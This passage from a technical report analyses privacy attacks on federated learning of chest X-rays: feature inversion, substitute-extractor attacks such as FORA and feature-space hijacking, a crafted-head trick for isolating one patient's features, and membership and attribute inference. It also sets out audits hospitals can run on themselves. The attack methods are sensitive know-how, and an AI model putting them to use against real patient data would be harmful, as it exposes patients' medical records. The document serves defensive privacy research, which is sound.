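An attacker who has recovered an X-ray's features from the head's upload can try to reconstruct the X-ray from them, which is called feature inversion. How well this works depends on how much detail the features keep and on whether the attacker has the extractor that produced them.

### With a public extractor

If the hospitals all use the same public network as their extractor, the attacker has it too and can search for an image with the right features. Shabbir and colleagues give the general form of this search. With squared distance as the measure of fit, the attacker looks for the image x′ that minimises

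‖E(x′) − h‖² + λ · R(x′)

where E is the extractor, h is the recovered feature vector and R penalises unnatural images, such as ones with large jumps between neighbouring pixels.

The other method is to train a decoder, a network that takes features and outputs an image. The attacker runs its own images x through the extractor E and trains the decoder D to reconstruct them by minimising ‖D(E(x)) − x‖². The attacker needs images similar to the client's and the extractor's outputs for them, but not the extractor's weights. The decoder also learns what such images usually look like, so it can fill in details that the features don't contain. Those details may be wrong, so even a sharp image of a chest may not match the patient's.

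Beitollahi, Bie and colleagues (2024) tested a decoder on a public ResNet-50 in *Parametric Feature Transfer*. In their scheme, FedPFT, clients run their images through a frozen public network, fit a Gaussian mixture (a sum of bell-shaped clusters) to the features of each class, and upload only the mixtures' parameters. The server draws artificial features from the mixtures and trains a head on them. In their tests, accuracy was at most about 4 percentage points lower than when clients uploaded the real features.

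They attacked both options to compare their privacy. The attacker had the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and the client had the 10,000 test images. The decoder was a diffusion model, which builds an image from noise in steps, guided here by the features. They left out the 1,000 test images most similar to a training image, because the decoder could have reproduced those from memorized training images. SSIM in the table is the structural similarity index.

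| What the attacker uses | Test images scored | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real features | All | 13.5 dB | 0.17 |
| Real features | The 1% whose reconstructions the attacker trusts most | 14.7 dB | 0.36 |
| Real features | The best 1% | 16.5 dB | 0.54 |
| Samples from the mixtures | The best 1% | 14.7 dB | 0.51 |
| The attacker's own images, with no attack | The best 1% | 14.7 dB | 0.50 |

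Only a small minority of reconstructions from real features are close to the originals. The average score is 13.5 dB, only a little above the 12 dB or so that a square of the average colour would score. But the attacker can partly tell which reconstructions to trust without seeing the originals. Beitollahi and colleagues generated ten images from each feature vector and kept the 1 percent of vectors whose ten images agreed most. When the public network was a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, the average rose to 15.6 dB and the most trusted reconstructions scored 17.9 dB.

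Samples from the mixtures gave the attacker almost nothing. Even the closest reconstructions were no closer to the client's images than pictures the attacker already had. A shared generator serves the same purpose as these mixtures, so the result is encouraging for schemes that upload one. But each class in the test had about 1,000 images. If a client has only one image of a class, the mixture fitted to that class is centred on the image's exact features, so the attacker is again decoding real features.

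Other schemes upload the average of each class's features. In *Stabilizing and Improving Federated Learning with Non-IID Data and Client Dropout*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images from such averages with three kinds of generative network. Their clients share the whole network, so the attacker has the extractor. The published reconstructions show nothing recognisable. The researchers suggest that averaging conceals individual images and that many non-linear layers are hard to invert. In most of their experiments, a client had 500 images of each of two classes, so each image contributed 0.2 percent of its class average.

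Salami, Buzzega and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Class-Incremental Learning with Hierarchical Generative Prototypes*, have clients upload the average and variances of each class's features from a public vision transformer. They drew a feature vector from one of these distributions, searched for an image whose features matched it, and got a shapeless picture. They also trained a small network to produce an image whose features matched those of a single real photograph. The result revealed at most the photograph's class.

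Salami and colleagues' attacks couldn't invert the exact features of a real photograph, so their failure on a sample from a distribution doesn't show that the sample is any safer. Beitollahi and colleagues probably got further with single images because their decoder had learned from 50,000 similar pictures, while Salami and colleagues' attacks had none. Both tests of class statistics also present their reconstructions as a few example pictures, from which we can learn little about the worst cases.

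Averages from a frozen extractor have another weakness, which follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a hospital uploads the average features of its n − 1 X-rays of some disease, then adds one patient and uploads the average again. Anyone who sees both averages and knows n can compute

new patient's features = n · (new average) − (n − 1) · (old average)

The subtraction works for a class of any size. But if the hospital retrains its extractor between uploads, the features of the older X-rays change too, and the subtraction no longer isolates one patient's features.

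### With a secret extractor

Most work on inverting features without the extractor comes from split learning, where the server receives every example's features directly. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* presents FORA, an attack in which an honest-but-curious server builds a substitute extractor.

The server trains the substitute Ê on public images while the client trains its own extractor E. It can't match the two image by image, because it has no image whose features under E it knows. It matches the two collections of features as a whole instead. A discriminator learns to tell the client's features from the substitute's, and the substitute learns to fool it. The substitute also minimises a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

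‖average of φ(Ê(public images)) − average of φ(E(private images))‖

Here φ transforms the features so that two collections with different spreads or shapes have different averages, even if their original averages were equal. After training ends, the server trains a decoder on the features the substitute extracts from public images. It then runs the decoder on the client's real features, which it saved from the last round.

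The matching matters because networks trained the same way still differ. In *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, three face classifiers that differ only in their random seeds each focus on different parts of the same face, so a decoder built for one may not work well for another.

*LightSplit* summarises FORA and three related attacks, which need different things:

| Attack | What the server needs besides the features | How it builds the substitute |
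|---|---|---|
| UnSplit | The extractor's architecture | It adjusts the substitute's weights and a dummy image in turn until the features match |
| PCAT | Its own layers and some of the private data | It trains a substitute whose features work with its own layers |
| SDAR | Its own layers and similar images | It does the same with its layers frozen, and uses discriminators to imitate the client's features |
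| FORA | Similar images | It matches the two collections of features |

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* tested all of these except SDAR on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with the network cut at four different places. PCAT used 5 percent of the private CIFAR-10 images and 10 percent of the private faces. FORA used no private images, only 5,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 faces for CelebA, all from other collections. The scores are in decibels.

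| Cut after | CIFAR-10: UnSplit | CIFAR-10: PCAT | CIFAR-10: FORA | CelebA: UnSplit | CelebA: PCAT | CelebA: FORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 11.03 | 22.10 | 25.87 | 9.26 | 13.45 | 17.72 |
| Layer 2 | 10.48 | 17.29 | 22.19 | 8.70 | 12.05 | 17.11 |
| Layer 3 | 11.14 | 13.18 | 18.93 | 10.66 | 11.63 | 14.19 |
| Layer 4 | 8.62 | 11.08 | 10.45 | 7.94 | 10.60 | 13.00 |

On CelebA at layer 2, these scores correspond to a typical pixel error of about 0.14 for FORA, 0.25 for PCAT and 0.37 for UnSplit, on a scale from 0 to 1. UnSplit has to find both the weights and the image, and on photographs that search is too large. It does better on simple pictures, and in *LightSplit*'s tests it recovered recognisable outlines of digits and clothes.

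*LightSplit* calls SDAR the state of the art among attacks by a passive server. In the paper's own run, SDAR scored 21.21 dB on undefended CIFAR-10 features, with the labels hidden from the server. The network and the cut were different from those in the table, so this score doesn't show whether SDAR is stronger than FORA.

Cutting the network at a deeper layer made images harder to reconstruct, and the smaller number of features doesn't fully explain why. At layer 4, the substitute for CIFAR-10 outputs 256 maps of 4 by 4 numbers. That is 4,096 features for an image of 3,072 values, enough to hold the whole image, yet no attack scored above 11.1 dB. The extra layers either discarded the detail or scrambled it beyond what these attacks could undo, and the scores don't show which. It would be risky to assume the detail was discarded, because Beitollahi and colleagues cut a much deeper network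 at its end and some of their images could still be reconstructed.

FedCG's extractor should be easy to imitate because it has only two convolutional layers. But it outputs 400 features per image, compared with 16,384 at layer 2 in the CIFAR-10 test, so a decoder has far fewer values from which to reconstruct the input.

FORA also worked with poor public data. With a fifth of the public images, the reconstructions lost a little quality but kept their outlines and most of their detail. When the server had no pictures of animals, the score on CIFAR-10 at layer 2 fell from 22.19 to 20.44 dB, and without pictures of vehicles it fell to 18.43 dB. The attack could still reconstruct images from the missing categories, because the substitute imitates how the extractor processes an image and doesn't need examples of every class. A substitute built from different kinds of network block worked about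 as well, so hiding the architecture gave little protection.

Using public images from CelebA's own test set instead of another collection made a large difference for faces, raising the score from 17.11 to 21.55 dB. Chest X-rays are probably closer to faces than to CIFAR-10 in this respect, since they all show the same thing and small differences in framing or technique matter more. If that guess is right, a server with X-rays from the same make of machine is probably a more serious attacker than one with an old public collection.

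### When the server sees only uploads

All four attacks start from exact features. Under the local-extractor split, the server has only what it can recover from the head's upload. A recovered vector may mix several patients or have the wrong length, and a decoder trained on clean features may then produce a different image. The vector may also come from an earlier version of the extractor than the one the substitute imitates. The scores above therefore apply to an attacker who has already recovered exact features, which is the harder step.

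*Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* already describes an attack that recovers features and inverts them to inputs when the extractor is public. If the extractor is secret, the server must also build a substitute for it. The four split-learning attacks use the client's features both to build that substitute and to reconstruct the inputs.

But the server could build part of the substitute from the uploads alone, without any private feature vectors. This is an inference from how PCAT and FORA work, not a measured result. The server has the client's head, so it can freeze the head and train a substitute on labelled public images until the two together classify the images correctly.

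However, the head doesn't completely determine the substitute. In LeNet-5 with FedCG's cut, the head's first layer turns 400 features into 120 numbers, so at least 280 independent directions in the feature space have no effect on the head's output. A substitute that works perfectly with the head can be wrong in all of them. With the deepest cut, the head turns 84 features into ten scores, and at least 74 directions have no effect. PCAT's results are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10 at layer 2, the cosine similarity between its substitute's features and the client's was 0.59, compared with 0.81 for FORA, which matches the features directly.

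A generator could supply some of the missing information. The server could generate as many artificial features as it wants and use them in place of the client's real ones when it matches the two collections. The FedPFT test doesn't rule this out, because the attacker in that test tried to turn the samples themselves into private images. In this attack, the samples would only help to build the decoder, and the vector recovered from the head would identify the patient. How much the generator helps depends on how well it copies the variation within a class, which also makes it useful for training.

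### Steering an extractor through the generator

*Unleashing the Tiger* describes feature-space hijacking, an attack on split learning in which a malicious server trains the client's extractor to produce features like those of its own extractor. The server first trains its extractor and a decoder together on public images, so that the decoder can reconstruct images from the extractor's features. It also trains a discriminator to tell its own features from the client's. It then sends the client gradients that make the two harder to tell apart, instead of gradients for the classification task. Once the features match, the server's decoder can reconstruct the private images from the client's features, and the server never has to copy the client's extractor.

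In *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*'s test on CIFAR-10, hijacking gave reconstructions about as good as FORA's, though some had the wrong colours. Hijacking is also easy to detect. In normal training, gradients are more similar for examples with the same label than for examples with different labels. Hijacking ignores the labels, so that difference disappears. A client that checked for this difference detected the attack and stopped training before the reconstructions were any good.

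A FedCG server sends no gradients, so this check can't be run. The server does send the generator, and each client trains its extractor to bring E(x) close to the generator's output. What follows is inferred from the two methods' losses. Steering the extractor through the generator should be weaker than hijacking it, partly because the client computes its own classification loss and the server can't switch it off. More importantly, the generator, averaged over the noise, pulls the features of every image in a class towards one point. This shrinks the differences between patients with the same diagnosis, which a decoder needs. Hijacking instead makes the client's features spread out the way the server's do, so different images keep different features.

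The server could still use the generator to make features easier to recover. It also supplies the head, so it could choose a point in feature space for one rare diagnosis and set a neuron in the head to respond only near that point. If a batch contained one patient with that diagnosis, dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient would give the patient's features. The classification loss doesn't prevent this, because a head that treats a rare diagnosis separately can still classify it well.

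### When a client is dishonest

Attacks by clients are older than gradient matching. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) describes a malicious client that trains an image generator against the shared network to produce images that the network assigns to a class only the victim has. The attacker then trains on these images under a false label, and the victim's training reveals more about the class as it corrects the resulting errors. The attack recovers a typical member of the class rather than a particular record, so it does the most harm when a class contains only one person's face.

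That attacker had to train a generator, whereas FedCG gives every client one, although it produces features instead of images. A hospital has its own extractor and X-rays, so it can train a decoder on them and run the generator's features through it. It might then see roughly what a diagnosis looks like at the other hospitals, including one it has never treated. As in 2017, this would normally show a typical case, but if only one patient in the federation has the diagnosis, the typical case would be that patient's X-ray.

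To target a particular patient in a larger class, the hospital needs that patient's features. The server can try to recover them from the victim's upload, and the hospital can supply the decoder. Training the two extractors towards the same generator makes them more alike, mainly by bringing their class centres together. It does much less to align the differences within a class, because it pulls the features of every patient with that diagnosis towards the same centre. The shared head aligns some of those differences, but only in the directions it uses.

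So a decoder taken straight from one hospital may do badly on another's features, as the comparison of random seeds in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* suggests. The colluders could improve the attack by starting from the dishonest hospital's extractor and adjusting that extractor with FORA's two losses. They would already have a network trained for the right task and real X-rays from a similar source, and the CelebA result indicates how much the right images can help. This too is an inference, but it looks like the more dangerous of the two routes through a shared generator because it needs no tampering that the victim could notice.

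### Testing the two steps together

A hospital can measure the whole attack on itself because it has its own X-rays, their true features and its own uploads. It should train one decoder on its true extractor and others on substitutes an attacker could build. An attacker could build one substitute from public X-rays, the head and the generator, and another from a different hospital's extractor. The hospital should then run each decoder on both the true features and the features recovered from its uploads.

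| Result | What is protecting the X-rays |
|---|---|
| The true extractor's decoder fails on the true features | The features keep too little detail, or the decoder is too weak |
| It works on the true features but fails on the recovered ones | Batch size and local training, which blur the recovered features |
| It works on both, but the substitutes' decoders fail | The secrecy of the extractor |
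| A substitute's decoder works on the recovered features | Nothing |

If the first row applies, the hospital should try a stronger decoder before it relies on the result. FORA's decoder is a simple network trained on squared error. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* itself reconstructed faces better by combining the substitute with a pretrained image generator. The hospital could also try the diffusion model from the FedPFT test.

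Recovered features often have the right direction but the wrong length, so the tester should rescale them before decoding. The generator's output for the same class gives a typical length. Without rescaling, the second row could appear to apply even though the attacker needs only this trivial correction.

The tester can use the same baseline as Beitollahi and colleagues, which scores the closest public X-ray as if it were a reconstruction. The tester should also decode each vector several times with a decoder that uses random noise, and report separately on the patients whose reconstructions agree most, since an attacker would pick out those patients.

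## Check for leakage of membership and personal attributes

An attacker who can't reconstruct a patient's X-ray may still find out that it was in the training data, or learn the patient's sex from what the hospital uploads. Reconstruction has to recover pixels, so it needs the input layers. Membership inference only determines whether a record the attacker already has was used in training, and attribute inference only recovers a single fact, so neither has to work back through those layers.

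### How membership inference works on part of a network

A network usually has a lower loss on records it was trained on than on similar records outside its training data. Suppose it gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.98 for a patient in the training data and 0.70 for a comparable patient who wasn't. The losses are about 0.02 and 0.36, so an attacker who labels every record with a loss below 0.1 as training data classifies both patients correctly. More elaborate attacks pass the outputs and gradients of several layers to a classifier trained on records whose membership the attacker knows.

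A server with only the head can't run a candidate record through the network, as explained earlier, but the head is enough for every step after the features h:

h → class scores → loss → gradient of the head

Computing h with a substitute extractor or another client's probably works less well than using the client's own. The head was trained on the client's features, and a different extractor produces slightly different features for every patient. This may raise the loss for both members and non-members and narrow the gap between their losses. Nobody seems to have measured how much the gap narrows.

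Attribute inference doesn't need the candidate's features. In the attack on speech models described earlier, the attacker trains a classifier on simulated uploads, then uses it to infer the speaker's attributes from the change in weights. The same method could work on a head, though a server without the extractor would have to simulate the uploads with a substitute extractor.

A malicious server can also make members easier to spot by causing a client's model to overfit. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) describes an attack in which the server does this by no longer sending the merged model to that client. Under the local-extractor split, the server could send the client back its own head and generator every round instead of the merged ones.

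### Why the last layer matters most

*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists partial sharing among the defences. How much it helps depends on which part the client shares. Mazzone and colleagues tested this one layer at a time, with an attacker who knew some of the private training records and used them to train an attack classifier. Half the test records were members, so random guessing would be 50 percent accurate. Combining several layers revealed little more about membership than the last of those layers alone.

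| Data and what the attacker uses | Accuracy with the last layer hidden | Accuracy with the last layer exposed | Reduction in leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, layer outputs | 50.81% | 64.49% | 17.8 times |
| Handwritten digits, gradients | 54.17% | 73.21% | 5.6 times |
| Shopping records, layer outputs | 55.12% | 90.10% | 7.8 times |

The reduction is the ratio between how far the two scores are above 50 percent. For the digits, they are 14.49 and 0.81 points above, which gives the paper's headline figure of 17.8. The protected layer in that case was the output layer, which every version of the local-extractor split uploads. The figure assumes that the attacker doesn't know the record's label. An attacker who knows the label can compute gradients, and hiding the layer then helps less.

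Mazzone and colleagues deliberately made these networks vulnerable by training them on very little data. They used 100 images of digits, shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, and 1,000 shopping records. On the digits, the attack did clearly better than guessing only after about 90 passes through the data. A FedCG client trains for much longer, making 20 passes per round for 100 rounds. The long local training that makes inputs harder to reconstruct also gives the network more time to memorise them.

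This is evidence against uploading the head, but weaker than it first appears, because the output of the last layer depends on the weights of every layer before it, and the attacker in these tests could run records through all of them. Mazzone and colleagues hid the last layer and exposed the rest. They didn't test the opposite case, in which a server has the last layer and only an imitation of the others. Their results show that memorisation is easiest to see at the output, but not that the last layer's weights contain it.

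Their results for attributes varied too much to favour any layer. They trained a network to classify the gender of people in photographs, then tried to infer from its gradients whether a batch showed Black people. The attack on the first fully connected layer scored 95, 53, 66 and almost 100 percent in four training runs of the same network. On handwritten letters, it failed completely to distinguish capitals from lower case. A team that audits only one training run could easily get a reassuring result by luck.

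### What happened when clients kept the head

If the leakage comes from the uploaded head, keeping the head on the device and uploading the feature extractor should help. Jourdan, Boutet and Frindel (2021), in *Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers*, tested this split on phone motion-sensor recordings from two datasets, MotionSense (24 people) and MobiAct (58 people). They trained a small network to recognise activities such as walking and climbing stairs. Clients uploaded its two convolutional layers and kept the upper fully connected layers.

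The server tried to infer each person's gender and whether they were overweight. It merged the uploads of only one group, such as the women, and sent the resulting model to every client. Each client trained it a little further on its own data and returned it. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) then guessed the attribute from the returned weights. This attack requires a malicious server.

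With full sharing, the attack inferred gender on MotionSense with about 90 percent accuracy. The reverse split lowered attack accuracy by 10 to 20 percent, depending on the dataset and the attribute. Adding noise lowered it less. Activity recognition also improved slightly with the reverse split. But a drop of 10 to 20 percent from 90 percent still leaves the attack well above chance.

Membership inference accuracy fell by 15 percent on average and came close to 50 percent, the level of guessing, on MotionSense. But the attack only tested whether a person had taken part in an earlier round of training, not whether a particular recording was in the data. A server normally already knows who took part because it receives the uploads.

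The study is also small. Each test used a fifth of the people, or about five on MotionSense. Jourdan and colleagues tried one kind of classifier and reported only its accuracy. They didn't test the local-extractor split, so we don't know from this study whether uploading the head instead would have leaked more.

Shared extractors can leak membership too. *The More, the Better?* (2021), which considers extractor sharing for detecting malicious web domains, reported no known adaptation of membership inference to a partial model. *Membership Information Leakage in Federated Contrastive Learning* (2024) later described an attack that needs only the extractor. The attack makes several altered copies of an image and checks how similar their features are. Contrastive training teaches an extractor to give such copies similar features, so the similarity should be higher for images the extractor trained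 on.

*CRIP* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. Each client fine-tuned a public ResNet-18 on 8 or 16 images per class and shared the extractor. The attacker trained its own copy in the same way on similar images, then used it to learn how members' features differ from non-members'. On three image collections, the attack did little or no better than guessing. When set to wrongly flag 1 percent of non-members, it correctly flagged only 1 to 2 percent of members. The attack used only features from near the end of the extractor, so another attack might find more.

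### An attack on uploaded classifiers

Ma, Yao and Xu (2024), in *PPIDSG*, argue that sharing the trained classifier is the main cause of leakage in federated learning. In their attack, an honest-but-curious server works from the models that clients upload. It runs fresh images through the victim's model and through the average of the other clients' models, and trains a small network to tell the two sets of predictions apart. It uses this network to decide whether an image belonged to the victim or to another client.

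On CIFAR-10, with ten clients and IID data, the attack was right 84.3 percent of the time against a defence that transforms the training images. An older attack with a single model scored 51.9 percent. The "non-members" here are other clients' training images, which differs from the usual membership test. For the four hospitals, the equivalent would be inferring which hospital treated a patient, and that can be sensitive too.

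The paper's main text names only two schemes that resist the attack, an image-encryption method called EtC and PPIDSG itself. The detailed results in the longer version, *PPIDSG* (2023), don't support that. They give the share of the victim's images and the share of the other client's images that the attack identified correctly. Averaging the two gives these scores for CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 50 percent:

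| Defence | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transformed images | 84.5% |
| Noise, five settings | 70 to 87.5% |
| Pruned gradients, three settings | 67.5 to 83.5% |
| EtC | 55.5% |
| PPIDSG | 54.5% |
| FedCG | 50% |

FedCG, which uploads a trained head, did best, and its score also stayed close to or below chance on the other three datasets. This is the most direct membership evidence available for the local-extractor split, but it has the same weakness as the reconstruction scores. Without a good substitute for the extractor, the server can't compute the predictions that the attack needs, so a score of 50 percent is expected. The same tests, however, recovered 83 to 100 percent of FedCG's labels.

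PPIDSG keeps both the extractor and the classifier on the device. Each client scrambles its images by cutting them into small blocks, then rotating, flipping and shuffling the blocks. It trains a generator to convert its original images into ones that resemble the scrambled images, and uploads only the generator. It trains the extractor and classifier on the generated images.

With this scheme, Ma and colleagues reached 70.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.2 percent for FedCG. But PPIDSG's classifier has about 38 million weights and FedCG used the small LeNet, so we can't attribute the difference to the sharing scheme. PPIDSG's generator takes the original images as input, so its first layer is the kind that the local-extractor split keeps private. Ma and colleagues couldn't run the usual reconstruction attack because the server lacks some parts of the training loss. An attacker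 might be able to guess those parts, just as attackers guess the head in the reverse split.

For the hospitals, the evidence still favours keeping the extractor local. Uploading it left handwritten characters almost as exposed to reconstruction as sharing everything did, and anyone who reconstructs an X-ray also learns that it was in the training data. Nobody knows how good a substitute extractor has to be for a membership attack on the head to succeed, so the hospitals have to test this themselves.

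### What a generator can memorise

A generator learns to produce outputs that look like its training data, and the easiest way to do that perfectly is to reproduce the data. In FedFG, if a client has n feature vectors and a flexible enough generator, the loss is lowest when the generator turns noise into exactly those n vectors (ignoring the optional extra noise). A limited network doesn't reproduce them exactly, but it gets closer when n is small and training is long. FedMD-CG's pull towards class averages protects individuals better, except in very small classes.

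*A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (2023) collects membership attacks on generative models. The simplest measures how far the candidate is from the nearest artificial sample. An attacker who has the generator itself can do better by searching for the noise that brings its output closest to the candidate. For a generator of features, that distance would be

d(h, y) = min over z of ‖G(z, y) − h‖

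where h is the candidate's feature vector and y its label. An unusually small distance suggests that the candidate was in the training data. The survey judges generators and discriminators riskier to share than artificial samples, because they may memorise more. A shared discriminator is especially useful to an attacker, since its job is to recognise real training examples. FedCG's clients keep theirs on the device.

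These attacks target generators of images or other raw data. Nobody appears to have published a membership test on a feature generator like FedCG's. The FedPFT experiment comes close, but it tested reconstruction. *FedFed* (2023) studies a related case where clients share part of the information in their data, with differentially private noise added. A membership attack identified fewer members in this case than when clients shared the complete data with the same level of noise. This suggests that sharing less information helps, but it doesn't measure what a generator memorizes.

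### An audit for the hospitals

Each hospital can start testing for leakage before it joins the federation. Mazzone and colleagues suggest that every party train a network on its own data and then attack that network. They treat the result as a worst case because the joint model learns from more records. After joint training, the hospital can attack the real uploads, much as clients in *FPLIER* (2026), a method for genetic data, can use their own records to attack the trained model.

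The hospital first needs members and non-members that differ only in membership. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) draws both from the same distribution and holds the non-members out of training. The hospital should pick patients at random before training starts and set aside all their X-rays as non-members. If it used last year's patients as members and this year's as non-members, the attack might only learn to recognise images from a new X-ray machine.

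The hospital then gives each X-ray several scores: the loss under the latest head, the fall in loss over all the rounds, and the distance d to the generator's nearest output. Typical X-rays will have a small d even if they weren't used in training, so it helps to subtract the same distance measured with a generator trained without that hospital's data. The hospital should compute the scores with its true extractor, another hospital's extractor and a substitute trained on public X-rays. The true extractor gives the worst case, and the other two show what the attackers in the threat statement could do.

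An attacker may have a different X-ray of the same patient. *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suri, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) studied this case with handwriting data. An attacker who knew the membership of as few as five people reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of up to 0.8. If half the candidates are members, calling everyone a member scores 0.67, so the leak is real but the attack is not near-perfect. Federated training was about as risky as pooling the data. For patients with several X-rays, the hospital should therefore keep one out of training and use it in the attack.

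Average accuracy can hide serious leaks. Suppose an attack identifies 20 of 1,000 members with certainty and guesses on everyone else. Its accuracy is 50.5 percent, which looks like chance, yet 20 patients have lost their privacy. The report should therefore start with the error rates at a strict setting:

| Measure | Value for guessing | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Members found when the attack wrongly flags 1% of non-members | 1% | Whether the attack can identify some patients with confidence |
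| The same at 0.1% | 0.1% | The most exposed patients, if there are enough records to measure it |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.5 | How often a random member scores higher than a random non-member |
| Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of members and non-members judged correctly | 50% | Comparison with published results |

*Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (2025) describes setting the threshold at the value that wrongly flags the desired share of known non-members. The hospital should then measure the result on a second set. At the 1 percent setting, an attack that only guesses would flag about 10 of 1,000 members, give or take 3, so 20 would be a clear warning. The 0.1 percent setting needs about 10,000 non-members for the same precision, which is more than a small hospital has. Such a hospital could instead repeat the training with different patients held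 out and pool the results.

The hospital should also report these rates by group. In *Mitigating Membership Inference Vulnerability in Personalized Federated Learning*, Jung, Biswas and Palamidessi (2025) trained separate models for the majority and minority groups among 200 clients. When the minority made up a tenth of the clients, the membership inference attack scored 81 percent on the minority and 51.5 percent on the majority. When the groups were equal in size, the score was 52 percent. The groups to check here are patients with rare diagnoses and the hospital with the fewest patients.

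Attributes need a separate test. Four hospitals are too few to train a classifier on their real uploads, but one hospital can simulate more by drawing many random subsets of its own X-rays, some mostly from women and some mostly from men, and training on each from the same starting head and generator. It then trains a classifier to predict from the uploads which kind of subset produced them. Some subsets should contain only a handful of patients, since learning something about so small a group nearly amounts to learning it about each patient. Because Mazzone and colleagues' scores for a single layer ranged from 53 to almost 100 percent, the hospital should repeat the test over several training runs and report the worst run as well as the average.

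## Measure accuracy when clients' data differ

A client joins a federation to get a more accurate network than it could train alone. Keeping the extractor on the device reduces that gain by an amount that depends heavily on how the clients' data differ. To measure the reduction, an evaluator compares three networks on the same test images: one the client trained alone, one from FedAvg and one from the scheme being tested.

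share of the gain kept = (scheme − local) / (FedAvg − local)

When Wu and colleagues gave each of eight clients 2,000 random CIFAR-10 images, local training reached 40.65 percent accuracy and FedAvg reached 49.61 percent. Sharing only the head reached 46.00 percent, which kept 60 percent of FedAvg's gain over local training. FedCG reached 49.15 percent, which kept 95 percent. On Fashion-MNIST with strong label skew, Luo and colleagues found that sharing only the head kept about 5 percent of FedAvg's gain and that FedCG did worse than local training. Both teams used LeNet-5 and split it into feature extractor and head at the same point.

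### What a client loses by training its extractor alone

In the CIFAR-10 test, FedAvg's extractor learned from all 16,000 images, while each private extractor learned from 2,000. The private part had about 5 percent of the network's weights, yet head sharing scored 3.6 points below FedAvg. Adding clients also helps head sharing less than it helps FedAvg. Going from four clients to eight raised FedAvg's accuracy by 2.4 points and head sharing's by 1.3.

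The loss of accuracy should be worst for classes that a client doesn't have. If a hospital has never treated tuberculosis, its extractor isn't trained to pick out the patterns that distinguish the disease, and a head trained elsewhere can't use patterns that the features leave out. A generator doesn't fix this, because in both FedCG and FedMD-CG the term that pulls the extractor towards generated features applies only to the client's own images and their labels. FedMD-CG also trains the head on generated features of missing classes, but that term doesn't involve the extractor. The head may therefore classify generated tuberculosis features correctly, but the extractor hasn't been trained to produce similar features from the hospital's first real case.

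### Why label skew pulls the heads apart

Researchers usually simulate label skew by using a Dirichlet distribution to split each class's examples among the clients. When the distribution's parameter is 10, all clients have similar class proportions. When it is 0.1, one client may hold most of a class and another none of it.

If a client has no examples of class k, y_k is always 0, so the gradient of the head's bias for that class, p_k − y_k, equals p_k, which is positive. Every step therefore lowers the bias of class k. It also moves the weights w_k in the direction −p_k·h, which lowers the class's score on features like the client's own. If three of the four hospitals have no tuberculosis cases, the server averages one head that can recognise the disease with three whose training has lowered its score.

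Luo, Chen and colleagues, who are not the FedMD-CG team, measured this divergence in *No Fear of Heterogeneity* (2021). They trained a seven-layer network with FedAvg on CIFAR-10, using ten clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. They ran the same test images through every client's network and compared the outputs layer by layer, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The outputs were less alike in deeper layers and least alike in the classifier. The classifier's weight vectors were also longer for classes with more training examples.

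To find out why accuracy fell, they froze the finished extractor and retrained the head on images from all the clients, which a real federation couldn't do. Accuracy rose from 58.6 to 64.7 percent, and a fiftieth of the images was enough for a clear improvement. They conclude that the classifier is the main reason accuracy falls on non-IID data, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Retraining the head helped at every level of skew, but it removed little of the extra loss from heavier skew. Lowering the Dirichlet parameter from 0.5 to 0.05 reduced accuracy by 16.3 points before retraining and by 15.0 points afterwards, so most of that extra loss probably comes from the extractor.

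Their practical remedy is for clients to upload the mean and covariance of each class's features, from which the server draws artificial features to retrain the head. This requires all clients to use the same extractor. FedCG's server does something similar by drawing every class equally often from the generators, but its training targets are the predictions of the clients' own heads, which carry those heads' biases.

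### The case for sharing the extractor instead

If heads differ most across clients, one option is to stop averaging them. Collins and colleagues argue for this with FedRep, which shares the extractor and gives each client its own head. *Personalized Federated Learning through Global Knowledge Distillation and Local Head Adaptation* (2026) also averages only the extractor, on the grounds that heads follow local label distributions.

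Collins and colleagues analyse a linear version in which client i's answers are

y = w_i · (Bᵀx)

All clients share B, which turns d inputs into a few features, and each client i has its own w_i. A client working alone needs a number of examples proportional to d. If n clients learn B together, each needs roughly d/n + log n. With 1,000 inputs and 100 clients, that is about 15 examples per client instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

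Under the local-extractor split in the same model, all clients share one non-zero w and each has its own B_i. For every client, some B_i still gives exactly the right answers. But each client has to find it from its own examples, and the number of examples it needs is again proportional to d.

Collins and colleagues also compared the two splits on real data, testing each client on its own kind of data. They started LG-FedAvg from random weights, without the long period of full sharing used in its original tests. The figures are percentages.

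| Data and classes per client | Local | FedAvg | FedAvg, then fine-tuned | LG-FedAvg | FedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 classes | 89.79 | 42.65 | 87.65 | 84.14 | 87.70 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 classes | 70.68 | 51.78 | 73.68 | 63.02 | 75.68 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 classes | 41.29 | 31.97 | 55.44 | 38.76 | 56.10 |
| Handwritten letters, 3 classes | 60.86 | 51.64 | 72.41 | 62.08 | 78.56 |

LG-FedAvg did worse than local training in all five CIFAR settings and only slightly better on letters and tweets. Its accuracy probably suffered because only a tenth of the clients took part in each round. Each private extractor therefore trained in about 10 of the 100 CIFAR rounds, while other clients kept changing the head. Four hospitals that all take part in every round should do better.

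FedAvg also did worse than local training here, so there is no gain to keep a share of, and the formula gives meaningless numbers. Fine-tuned FedAvg is a better reference in such cases. Each client retrains only the head of the finished network on its own data. In this test, ten passes of retraining nearly matched FedRep in several settings.

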